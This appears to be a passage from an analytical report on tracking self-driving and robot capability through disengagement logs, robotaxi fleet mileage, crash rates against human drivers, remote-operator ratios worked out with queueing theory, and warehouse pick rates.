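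The doubling rate therefore did not hold, but the new data are only weak evidence for a faster one. Nearly all the improvement came in two bursts, one between 2022 and early 2023 and the other in late 2025, with more than two years of little progress between them. The share was 0.8% in December 2025 and has risen slightly since. Any doubling time calculated from this series depends heavily on the start and end dates chosen.

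Roth fits a curve to six points and obtains a doubling time of 0.97 years, but at least two of the dates are wrong. The fit puts version 13.2.9 in mid-2024, almost a year before its release, and version 12.6.4 in mid-2023, although Tesla was still developing version 12.5 in September 2024. With the correct dates, the early growth would be slower and the recent jump steeper.

Comparing the same drivers across versions would remove the effect of changing volunteers. Roth could make this comparison for only 17 people between versions 13 and 14. Twelve of them did at least as well on version 14, and the average share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by 1.6 percentage points. The comparison leaves out anyone who had no critical disengagement on one of the versions, so it probably understates the improvement. The overall figures also show an improvement, but 17 drivers are too few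 to confirm a fourfold gain.

### Tesla's own figures

Tesla publishes collision rates instead of disengagement rates. Tesla North reports the company's figure of 5.1 million miles per major collision with FSD engaged. That figure measures the driver and the software together, so attentive drivers can keep it high even when the software makes frequent mistakes.

Crash data for the past year are also less favourable than the tracker's data. Motorhead, a critic of the company, counts 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in the first nine months of 2026, up from about 350 a year earlier, and finds that crashes grew faster than miles. More city driving could explain part of the increase. Drivers may also pay less attention when they seldom need to intervene, so crashes per mile could rise even as the software improves.

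The European submission includes something closer to a controlled test, in which Tesla drove fixed routes in six cities and scored more than 230,000 encounters with features such as crosswalks and traffic lights. FSD passed more than 99% of all encounters and 98.9% of the 6,974 at roundabouts. Repeating these routes with each new version, under the same scoring rules, would produce a capability trend that didn't depend on which owners volunteer or where they drive.

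Tesla evidently collects data on driver interventions. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter* describes a display that shows owners how far their car has driven since the last intervention. The display may affect the logs if some drivers hesitate to end a long streak.

In November 2026 Tesla claimed that version 15 had improved the critical intervention rate 25-fold. Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, notes that the company gave neither the starting figure nor the driving conditions. Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, cites Electrek's estimate that the claim would imply about 50,000 miles between critical interventions. That is roughly 25 times the tracker's figure for version 14, but Tesla may define a critical intervention differently than the volunteers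 do.

A 25-fold gain is 4.6 doublings, which would take nearly eight years at METR's rate. By the 3/n rule, volunteers would have to log about 150,000 miles without a critical disengagement to show with 95% confidence that version 15 averages at least 50,000 miles between them. The first cars received version 15 on 21 November, and they again belong to early-access users, whose few drives produced the misleading peak at version 14.1.

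## Robotaxi fleets, driverless miles and paid rides

A Tesla owner can correct the car's mistakes, but a robotaxi, a self-driving car used for paid rides, often has nobody in the driver's seat. Its operator must trust the software enough to send it out alone, so growth in driverless service looks like direct evidence of capability. Waymo leads the US market and publishes the longest record.

### Waymo's growth since 2020

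A driverless mile is one that a car travels with no human driver inside, with or without passengers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) report in *Rise of the machines* that Waymo drove 74,000 such miles in Phoenix in 2020, the year it opened its service there to the public. San Francisco followed in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Dividing the study's crash counts by its crash rates gives approximate mileage for 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cumulative total reached 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to Chowdhry (2026) in *Waymo*, and 271.3 million by June 2026, according to Waymo's safety data page.

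| Period | Driverless miles | Growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.07 million | – |
| 2021 | 0.3 million | 4 times |
| 2022 | about 0.7 million | about 2 times |
| 2023 | 9 million | about 13 times |
| 2024 | 40 million | 4.4 times |
| 2025 | 121 million | 3 times |
| First half of 2026 | 101 million | 1.7 times, at an annual rate |

Waymo's annual mileage doubled about every six months between 2023 and 2024 and every seven or eight months between 2024 and 2025. Growth has slowed further since. The cumulative total was 96 million miles in June 2025, according to EVMagz, and 127 million in September, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). The differences between successive quarterly totals work out to an average of 2.4 million miles a week in the third quarter of 2025, 3.3 million in the fourth, and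 3.9 million in both the first and second quarters of 2026.

Waymo's weekly rides also grew quickly, but the growth then slowed. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, so the number doubled every five months. The article suggested that Waymo could reach a million a week by early 2026 if growth continued at that rate. In February 2026, the figure was about 400,000.

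Waymo seldom discloses its fleet size. CBT News put the fleet at 1,500 cars in May 2025 (*Waymo will double its robotaxi fleet by 2026*), and Stumpf put it at about 4,000 in October 2026 (*Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Herger (2026) reproduces Bloomberg's September estimates for 13 metropolitan areas (*4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). They add up to more than 3,600 cars, including more than 2,100 in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

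Those estimates can also be used to calculate the number of rides. California's regulator recorded about 357,000 Waymo rides a week in September, according to Hubbard. If cars elsewhere gave as many rides each, the national total was around 610,000 a week. Herger asks in a headline whether it might be 4 million a month, but cars outside California would then have to give about 55 rides a day each, compared with 24 in California.

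| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan areas | 4 (June 2025) | 13 (September 2026) | 8–9 months |
| Vehicles | 1,500 (May 2025) | 4,000 (October 2026) | 12 months |
| Driverless miles per week | 2.4 million (third quarter of 2025) | 3.9 million (second quarter of 2026) | 12 months |
| Rides per week | 250,000 (April 2025) | about 610,000 (September 2026, estimated) | 13 months |

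The number of cities grew fastest because Waymo launched in most of the new ones with small fleets. Dallas had about 100 cars in September, and Denver had only dozens.

### Better driving, more places or more cars

A fleet can grow because the cars drive better, because they are allowed to drive in more places, or because the company buys more of them. Most of Waymo's recent growth in rides came from buying cars. Each car gave about 167 rides a week in spring 2025, and at most about 170 a week in California in September 2026. The California figure is a maximum because it is calculated from Bloomberg's estimates of the minimum fleet size.

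Waymo also widened its operating domain. In Dallas, it first served people from a waiting list, then opened to everyone in August 2026 (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). At that time, it was testing driverless cars at an airport and preparing to test them on freeways, the last step before offering freeway trips to the public. In October, it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

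Widening the operating domain is better evidence of capability than adding cars to streets the software already handles, but area is a crude measure of the domain. A square mile of quiet suburb counts the same as a square mile of downtown, and a freeway adds high speeds without adding much area. None of these figures shows whether the software improved or the operator decided to use abilities the software already had.

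### What limits a fleet

Fleet growth depended heavily on vehicle supply. In May 2025 Waymo planned to add 2,000 cars and reach 3,500 by 2026, and its fleet was slightly larger than that by September 2026. Waymo (2025) described a factory in Mesa, Arizona, that would fit its equipment to thousands of Jaguars. An analyst could therefore have forecast the fleet's size from the purchase plan without knowing how the software would improve.

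Waymo is moving to the Ojai, a cheaper van, and had about 300 in commercial service in August, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026). Stumpf cites a report that the company wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Growing from 4,000 to 20,000 in 14 months means doubling every six months, twice as fast as the fleet has grown since May 2025. Reaching 20,000 would show that Waymo had obtained enough vans and funding, and that regulators still accepted its software.

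Waymo relies on money from investors. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, as Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*. Waymo raised $16 billion early in the year, according to Semafor's *Robotaxi firms eye global expansion* (2026), and later borrowed $5 billion.

Permits can expand the reported service area before the service itself grows. In August, California approved Waymo's expansion into 18 counties. Hubbard found that the company's next filing listed 6,298 census tracts, up from 1,796, though Waymo had said it would open the new areas gradually.

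A fleet can also drive more miles while giving fewer rides, so the two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about growth. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo drove 18% more miles in California than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides, and the share of miles without a rider rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, or that service was still recovering from a freeway suspension of more than two months.

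### The threshold effect

Driverless mileage can stay near zero for years while the software improves, and then rise quickly. Suppose that a system's failure rate falls steadily. Until it reaches a level that the company and its regulators accept, every car needs a paid safety driver, and the company has little reason to run a large fleet. If the company removes the drivers at time t*, its driverless miles might then follow

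M(t) = M₀ · 2^((t − t*)/d)

where M₀ is the initial mileage and d the doubling time. The supply of vehicles, money, permits and customers largely determines d. The date of take-off therefore gives some information about when the software became good enough, but the slope afterwards says little about how fast it is improving. Two companies with fairly similar software can differ enormously in driverless miles if only one has crossed the threshold.

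Tesla's robotaxi safety report counts miles driven without a safety monitor in the car from 22 January 2026. The total had reached only 380,000 by late July but passed one million by 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). In October, the robotaxis drove 558,000 such miles in one week. The owners' logs show no comparable jump between software versions 14.2 and 14.3. The robotaxis may run different software, but removing the monitors is enough to explain a large part of the increase.

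Waymo's history fits this pattern less well. It removed the driver in Phoenix in 2020 but drove fewer than about a million driverless miles a year until 2023. The growth rate itself jumped in 2023, so this was not just steady exponential growth, which also looks flat at first. The jump suggests a second threshold, when the company became willing and able to run the service at scale.

### Comparing Tesla and other operators

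Vehicle registrations are a poor guide to the size of a robotaxi service. *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Tesla had 1,507 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in mid-November and Waymo had 1,321. It notes that a registered car may not yet carry passengers. In Bloomberg's September estimates, only about 500 Waymo cars were in service in the state. According to Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026), Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs, its two-seat cars without a steering wheel, by the end of November, but riders had spotted only 518.

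Mileage gives a different ranking. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) compares Tesla's best week, 558,000 miles, with Waymo's second-quarter weekly average of 3.90 million. In Austin alone, Tesla's 438,000 miles in one October week exceeded Waymo's 406,000. However, Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends, so the comparison is between Tesla's latest week and Waymo's spring average.

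In December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether the total included miles with a supervisor on board. Waymo's 271.3 million miles exclude such miles. Zoox's 1.2 million California miles in 2025 were test miles, which can include miles with safety drivers. The distinction between supervised and driverless operation also matters for Baidu and for Pony.ai, which Semafor describes as a serious competitor to Waymo. A ranking of these companies would have to separate driverless rides from rides with staff on board, and cars in service from cars built.

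### Cruise's growth and closure

Cruise expanded quickly after it removed its drivers, but it didn't regularly publish its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted the Cruise driverless crashes that a person would probably or possibly have reported to the police, and found 3 in 2022, 38 in 2023 and none in 2024. Cruise had stopped driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, a crash that they note was enough to shut down the programme.

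Cruise's driverless fleet was growing in the summer of 2023, but within months the company had none, so a forecast that extended the growth would have wrongly predicted a large fleet. The growth had reflected the company's willingness and permission to run driverless cars, and both could end in a few weeks even if the software had not suddenly become worse, as was the case here.

A crash rate might have given some warning. In San Francisco, where most of Cruise's crashes happened, Waymo had 2.44 comparable crashes per million miles in 2023. At that rate, Cruise would have had to drive nearly 16 million miles to have 38 crashes, far more than the 9 million Waymo drove that year. Cruise probably crashed more often than Waymo, but outsiders couldn't be sure without its commercial mileage, which its test reports left out.

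### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Comparing crash rates is difficult because robotaxi companies report minor contacts that most people would never report. Teoh and his co-authors at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, started with 1,692 federal reports on several companies' vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents, then excluded events off public roads, events that were not crashes and cars under manual control, which left 736.

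They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, 64 of which involved driverless Waymo cars. They based the human rate on police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways, where Waymo did not yet run driverless cars.

| Area | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles | Difference |
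|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95% interval for the overall reduction runs from 60% to 75%, so chance can't explain it. The Austin result is based on two Waymo crashes, too few to draw a conclusion from. Deaths are also too rare to compare. At the human rate in the study, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced 1.1 fatal crashes on average, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time.

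Waymo's own analysis, which runs through June 2026, covers five times as many miles as the IIHS study. Waymo found 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. IIHS found a reduction of 81%, from 1.49 to 0.28.

Although the percentages are similar, IIHS and Waymo use very different estimates of how often human drivers crash. In San Francisco, IIHS puts the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, but correcting for that raises the IIHS figure only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because IIHS used the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the places where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. That weighting is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on it.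 Waymo's San Francisco rate is 90% below its own benchmark and would be about 64% below the corrected IIHS figure.

### Objections to the comparison

Streetsblog USA (2026) argues that average human driving is far too low a standard. The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a system "safe". A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody records their mileage. Comparing Waymo with newer cars, which have better safety equipment, changes the result only slightly. An insurance study cited by Waymo found that it had 88% fewer property damage claims than all vehicles and 86% fewer than recent models.

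Waymo's cars may also drive on easier roads than human drivers do. Nearly half of their crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The researchers had no mileage data by speed limit, so they could not correct for this. Slow streets have more junctions and pedestrians, so any bias in the comparison of minor crashes could go either way, though lower speeds should make injuries rarer.

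Empty cars are a clearer source of bias. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the study's crashes, 31 had nobody inside. This lowers Waymo's injury rate but not its overall crash rate. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not a car is occupied, and its crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle are 82% below the human benchmark.

The researchers' judgement about which crashes people would report was subjective, but it probably worked against Waymo. They counted every "maybe" as reportable, and found signs of police involvement in only 68% of the cases they had marked "yes". More seriously, crash rates omit failures without a collision, such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance.

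### Crash rates as a measure of capability

Crash rates follow the quality of driving more closely than fleet size does, and they can reveal improvements that a vehicle count cannot. Waymo's notes on its method include an example with 34 airbag-deployment crashes in 71.1 million miles, apparently its total at an earlier date. Its current figures imply about 80 in 271.3 million. If the counts are comparable, the rate fell from 0.48 per million miles in the earlier period to 0.23 since, a difference too large to be due to chance. Changes in method or in the mix of cities could explain part of the drop.

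A crash rate can also stay flat while capability rises. Teoh and colleagues cite a 2017 study that found the crash rate of Google's self-driving cars, later Waymo, was 64% below the human rate, and a 2024 study that found Waymo's was 55% below. Their own study found 68%. Between the first study and the last, the company opened a driverless service and expanded it to several large cities. It used some of its progress to drive in harder conditions, as companies did when they moved test cars to busier streets.

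A better measure would therefore track which roads and weather a fleet can handle at a given crash rate. Waymo's published comparison still excludes freeways and comes from cities with little snow. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo opened to the public in Denver in September 2026. Denver will provide winter data, but slowly. At the fleet's average of roughly 1,100 miles per car per week, 50 cars would drive about 1.4 million miles in six months. At Waymo's usual rate, they would have about one injury crash over that distance, so even if snow doubled the rate, one winter's data would probably not reveal the increase.

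## How many robots one remote operator supports

US robotaxi companies all employ remote workers, who may help a car even on a driverless mile. The number of vehicles per remote worker on duty depends partly on how much help the vehicles need, but also on what the workers do, how large the fleet is and how long a vehicle can wait for an answer. Goldman Sachs expects the ratio to rise from 6 vehicles per worker now to 26 by 2035, according to Wong in *China’s robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*.

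### Advising, driving and watching

In remote assistance, a distant person advises a robot that keeps control of its own motion. Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, gives the example of a construction zone where the car's software can't determine which lane is closed because some traffic cones have fallen over. The car slows down or stops and sends its sensor data to an operator, who replies that the left lane is open. The software checks this reply against the sensor data and either proceeds or does not proceed.

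One adviser can serve many vehicles in turn. The number depends on how often the vehicles send requests, how long each answer takes and how long a vehicle can safely wait. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says that a truck whose request goes unanswered will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

In teleoperation, a distant person directly controls a robot's motion. An operator can drive only one vehicle at a time, so if vehicles need driving for a share f of their working time, one operator can support at most 1/f of them. If they need it 10% of the time, the limit is ten vehicles. Teleoperation also needs a fast connection. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on the US industry by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

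In passive monitoring, a person watches several vehicles continuously and has to notice problems without an alert. The number of vehicles per person depends on how many one person can pay attention to, or on a legal staffing minimum. Better software doesn't raise that number until the company or the regulator lets each person watch more vehicles.

Some companies combine these kinds of work. Zoox told the senator that its staff monitor the fleet but give guidance only when a car requests it. Waymo's staff give advice, but a few specialists also have a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo said in February that nobody had used the tool outside training.

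### Waymo's 70 agents

Waymo reported in *Advice, not control*, a blog post of 17 February 2026, that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time. Its 3,000 vehicles drove more than 4 million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. The ratio is nominally about 43 vehicles per agent. Futurism, a technology news site, put the ratio at about 41 and took it as support for Waymo's claim that software controls the cars nearly all the time.

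Many of those 3,000 cars are parked, charging or being cleaned at any given moment, and a parked car rarely needs advice. The number on the road can be estimated from the mileage:

cars on the road = weekly miles / (168 × v)

where 168 is the number of hours in a week and v is the average speed. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles every hour. At 20 mph, that takes about 1,190 cars, or 17 per agent.

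| Average speed | Cars on the road | Cars per agent | Largest share that 70 agents can help at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 2,380 | 34 | 3% |
| 15 mph | 1,590 | 23 | 4% |
| 20 mph | 1,190 | 17 | 6% |
| 25 mph | 950 | 14 | 7% |
| 30 mph | 790 | 11 | 9% |

The average speed should include time at red lights and pick-up points, because cars can need help there too. Waymo didn't give this average, and the number of cars per agent varies threefold across the speeds in the table. The nominal ratio of 43 would be right only if all 3,000 cars were on the road day and night, averaging 8 mph. Miles driven per agent-hour can be calculated without knowing the speed, and Waymo's cars drove about 340 miles for each hour an agent was on duty.

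These are weekly averages. If twice as many cars as usual are out on a Saturday evening and 70 agents are still on duty, each agent covers 34 cars at 20 mph. More agents are employed than are on duty at any one time. Keeping 70 on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 290 people working 40 hours each, which is roughly 10 vehicles per employee. Goldman's figure of 6 may be lower than Waymo's partly because it counts employees rather than agents on duty.

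The last column of the table shows that 70 agents can't secretly be driving a fleet with about 1,200 cars on the road if each agent helps one car at a time. Human Progress makes the same argument from the paper ratio. At 20 mph, at least 94% of cars must be driving without a person's help at any moment. The true share could be 95% or 99.9%, and the difference matters a great deal for judging the software.

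### Why the ratio is not an intervention rate

Cruise published its staffing and how often its cars received help shortly after it grounded its fleet in 2023. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* reports that remote assistance sessions took up 2–4% of driving time and that there was one agent for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Waymo's corrected ratio more than two years later was almost the same, at 17 cars per agent.

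With similar staffing, Waymo's cars could have needed as much help as Cruise's, or far less if many of Waymo's agents were idle. Waymo says that improvements to its software have materially reduced requests per mile, but it hasn't published the rate.

Cruise's agents also had idle time. Fifteen cars that each need help 2% of the time occupy 0.3 of an agent, and twenty cars at 4% occupy 0.8. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that the company had deliberately overstaffed its small fleet to handle local bursts of requests, and expected a larger fleet to need fewer agents per car. Cruise answered more than 98% of sessions within three seconds, according to Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*, which reproduces Vogt's post and a CNBC report.

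Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, supports that expectation. The average number of agents busy at once, called the load, is

a = N × r × s

where N is the number of cars on the road, r the number of requests per car per hour, and s the average time in hours that an agent spends on each. Because requests arrive at irregular intervals, a company needs more than a agents to keep waits short. In the standard model, where requests arrive independently, the extra staff needed grows roughly with the square root of the load, so it is proportionally smaller for a large fleet.

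The invented example below starts with cars that need an agent for 3% of their time on the road, the middle of Cruise's range. It gives the fewest agents needed to keep the share of requests that have to wait at or below 2%.

| Cars on the road | Time each car needs an agent | Load | Agents required | Cars per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 0.6 | 4 | 5 |
| 20 | 1.5% | 0.3 | 3 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 3% | 30 | 43 | 23 |
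| 1,000 | 1.5% | 15 | 25 | 40 |

With identical cars, the large fleet has nearly five times as many cars per agent as the small one. A company could therefore report a steep rise in this ratio just by buying more cars. When the cars need half as much help, the ratio rises by about 70% in the large fleet but only by a third in the small one, so much of an improvement can fail to show up in a small pilot's ratio.

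The number of cars one agent can support also depends on how long requests can wait. If the company let about half of all requests wait, it could run the large fleet with 33 agents instead of 43, or 30 cars per agent. With half-minute sessions, the delayed requests would wait about ten seconds on average. That might be acceptable for a car that can keep driving while it waits, but less so for one blocking a lane.

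Companies also decide when a car should send a request. Cruise's cars often sent one before they were certain to need help, and many resolved the problem before anyone looked. Waymo says its cars do the same for the vast majority of their requests. Waymo's agents also handle simple checks, such as whether a car is clean or occupied. If the cars waited longer to send requests, there would be fewer sessions, but cars that do need help might stay stopped for longer.

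### The San Francisco power failure

The queueing example assumes that one car's request doesn't make another's more likely. That assumption failed on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) described the effect on its fleet in a filing to the state's utilities regulator.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. This caused no notable problems for the first few hours of the power outage. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual volume, and agents took longer to reply. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off.

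Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made the 1,593 stops of two minutes or more described above, about two per car. In more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, so someone had to retrieve a car at most about 60 times. Waymo says that not all the stops involved dark traffic lights. Some may have been due to ordinary congestion or other drivers' behaviour.

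The regulator defines these stops as ones in which a car can't proceed without outside help, but Waymo argues that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the help was necessary. Waymo normally treats its stoppage data as confidential and disclosed the total only for this event.

A ratio of cars to agents that works on an ordinary evening can be far too high in an emergency. In the invented fleet of 1,000 cars, 43 agents handling half-minute sessions can answer 86 requests a minute and normally receive 60. If each car starts sending requests twice as often, more than 100 cars will be waiting within five minutes.

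Waymo responded by adding an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights and a way to mark an area as blacked out. Marking an area gives the cars there more context, so they send fewer requests. This makes the fleet less dependent on people during a power cut, but it would hardly affect the staffing ratio on a normal day.

Other companies face similar surges. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if the staff become overloaded. In September 2025, several cars run by Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, pulled over because of a hailstorm in Beijing. Wong describes an operator who spent hours checking that each car had stopped safely and calling the passengers. In both cases the cars had a safe fallback, but each company gave fewer rides.

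### What seven companies would not disclose

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about their remote staff. One of his 14 questions was how often remote sessions took place, per mile or per trip, and how many changed what the vehicle did. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) reported on 31 March that none of the companies had disclosed how often its staff intervened.

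Their reasons varied. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, wrote that its rate was changing quickly and that comparisons would be misleading without a standard definition. Waymo called the rate a trade secret. It also claimed confidentiality for its ratio of operators to vehicles, although the same letter gives the number of agents on duty and the size of the fleet.

Waymo also argued that the number of requests doesn't matter for judging its software, because the software resolves most of them itself. That is a good reason to publish both the number of requests sent and the number of cases in which an agent's answer changed the car's plan. The second number, which Markey had asked for, would be much closer to an intervention rate than a staffing ratio is.

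In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By 2026 that share had fallen to about 6%, which the company attributes to better lane changes and avoidance. But the change in share doesn't show how much less help its cars need overall. Suppose there were 100 interactions over some distance in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles. If the other 10 stayed constant, the total over the same distance in 2026 would be about 11. If the total stayed at 100, interactions about obstacles would have fallen to 6 and all others would have risen to 94.

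Tesla was the only one of the seven to say its remote operators may drive its cars in service. They can take direct control only when a car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla describes this as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. Otherwise, the operators watch a queue of requests and connect to a car only when the software assigns it to them.

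Tesla named two centres, in Austin and Palo Alto, but did not say how many people work in them, so nobody outside the company can calculate the ratio of cars to operators. That ratio would not be comparable with Waymo's anyway, because Tesla's operators occasionally drive the cars as well as giving advice.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that frequent help, even without remote driving, would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. Waymo replied that its agents advise and do not drive. They don't watch the cars continuously, they answer requests within seconds, and the car's software can reject their suggestions. Miller adds that human taxi drivers call their dispatchers for advice and that nobody takes this as evidence that they can't drive.

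A car that recognises an ambiguous situation and stops for advice is safer than one that guesses, so a request for help isn't necessarily a failure. But the advice can be wrong. The senator's report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The software can reject advice, but that didn't prevent the error. A staffing ratio doesn't measure how often agents are wrong or how often the cars follow their advice.

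Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Markey asked NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, to investigate remote operations. If NHTSA required companies to report requests for remote assistance under one definition, analysts would have a regular count of the help that driverless cars receive, which California's disengagement reports never provided for commercial services.

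### Ratios in China

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) set a minimum of one remote safety officer for every three fully autonomous taxis running without a safety officer on board. Such taxis are allowed only in designated areas and with the city government's approval. The remote officers must be able to take control of a vehicle and handle emergencies, so their job differs from that of Waymo's agents.

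A company that follows this rule has no more than three cars per officer, whether its cars need help every hour or once a month. Human Progress reports that the requirement has since loosened. If the new limit were six, a company could double its ratio without changing its software.

Goldman's estimate of six vehicles per worker can't be compared directly with the Chinese minimum or with Waymo's 17, because it may cover different countries and kinds of staff. If the ratio rose from 6 to 26 by 2035, it would double about every four years, much more slowly than Waymo's fleet has grown recently. Some of the increase would come from pooling requests across larger fleets, as in the queueing example.

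Pony.ai's operators gave Wong better evidence of progress by describing requests they no longer receive, for tasks the cars once could not reliably do alone. The cars used to stop behind a vehicle parked at the roadside and wait for guidance, but now they usually drive around it. They also pass slow vehicles and street-cleaning trucks without help. Without counts, the operators' accounts can't show how fast the need for help has fallen.

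The operators also now spend more of their time on passengers, reminding them to fasten seat belts, telling them where to put luggage or calming someone alarmed by a normal U-turn. If a company gives its remote staff this work as driving requests decline, the number of cars per operator can stay the same even though the cars drive better. Waymo has a separate team for rider support, so comparing the two companies would first require separating driving help from rider support.

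### Warehouse arms and other robots

Warehouse robots also get help from people, and some suppliers expect that to continue. Plus One Robotics' parcel-handling robots have made more than two billion picks. Christina Gomez-Terry, the company's vice president of operations, told Robotics & Automation News that she sees human help as long-term because people will keep packing boxes and pallets unpredictably.

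Gomez-Terry suggested a design target of at least an hour's work before a robot needs human intervention, but gave no number of robots per operator. If each robot arm meets that target exactly and each intervention takes a remote operator one minute, each arm occupies a sixtieth of an operator's time. With 30 arms per operator, about half of the requests would have to wait, and those that did would wait two minutes on average.

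A warehouse could probably accept each robot arm losing about two minutes an hour while waiting for and receiving help, since the delay would block no traffic. A robotaxi stopped at a junction needs an answer much sooner, so the same number of requests would require more operators. One operator can therefore support more arms than cars, even if the arms are no more capable.

Remote staff can't resolve every failure, because someone sometimes has to go to the robot and replace a part. Gomez-Terry describes hoses that tear after half a million cycles, and not always in the same place. An operator ratio doesn't count this work, just as Waymo's count of 70 agents leaves out the crews who retrieve stranded cars. A company could also raise its ratio by moving work from remote operators to people on the warehouse floor.

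A delivery robot stopped on a wide pavement can wait for advice much longer than one stopped halfway across a road. The choice of route therefore affects how many operators a fleet needs.

Cleaning and household robots may need a remote operator to steer them as well as advise them, as Loki Robotics' cleaning robots sometimes do. If each robot needed steering for a fifth of its working time, one operator could support at most five, and fewer if several needed help at once. Halving that share would raise the limit to ten. The share of working time under remote control would measure these robots' capability more directly than the number of operators, and it would also help determine how much of the wage bill remains.

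## Picks per hour and error rates of warehouse arms

Each item a warehouse arm handles is a trial, so one busy arm can produce tens of thousands of results a week. Operators summarise these results as throughput and an error rate. Throughput is measured here in picks (items taken out) or stows (items put away) per hour. The error rate is the share of attempts that fail or cause a defect, such as a dropped, damaged or wrong item. Both figures depend on which items reach the arm and on what the company counts as an attempt. Amazon's researchers have published enough detail about three of the company's systems to show how large these effects are.

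### The 2017 Amazon Robotics Challenge

From 2015 to 2017, Amazon ran a competition for robots that pick and stow items. Sixteen teams entered in 2017. In the final, a robot had to stow 16 items in a container that already held 16 others, then pick the items on an order list. The teams first saw half of the items 45 minutes before each run. The winner, Cartman, moved along straight rails instead of using a jointed arm. In 27 minutes, it stowed 14 of the 16 items and picked all nine available items on its list.

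*Vulcan Pick* (Park, Kulick and colleagues), a later paper from Amazon, gives the winning robot, Cartman, a 72% grasp success rate at 30 seconds an attempt. That figure comes from a test the Cartman team ran after completing its contest design, in which the robot succeeded in 622 of 863 attempts over 7.2 hours (Morrison, Tow and colleagues, 2017, *Cartman*). The team chose the 17 items and left out a mesh cup that the robot couldn't grasp when the cup lay on its side. In the final, Cartman succeeded in 33 of 52 attempts, or 63%. The 95% interval for that result runs from roughly 50% to 75%, so the two rates may differ only by chance.

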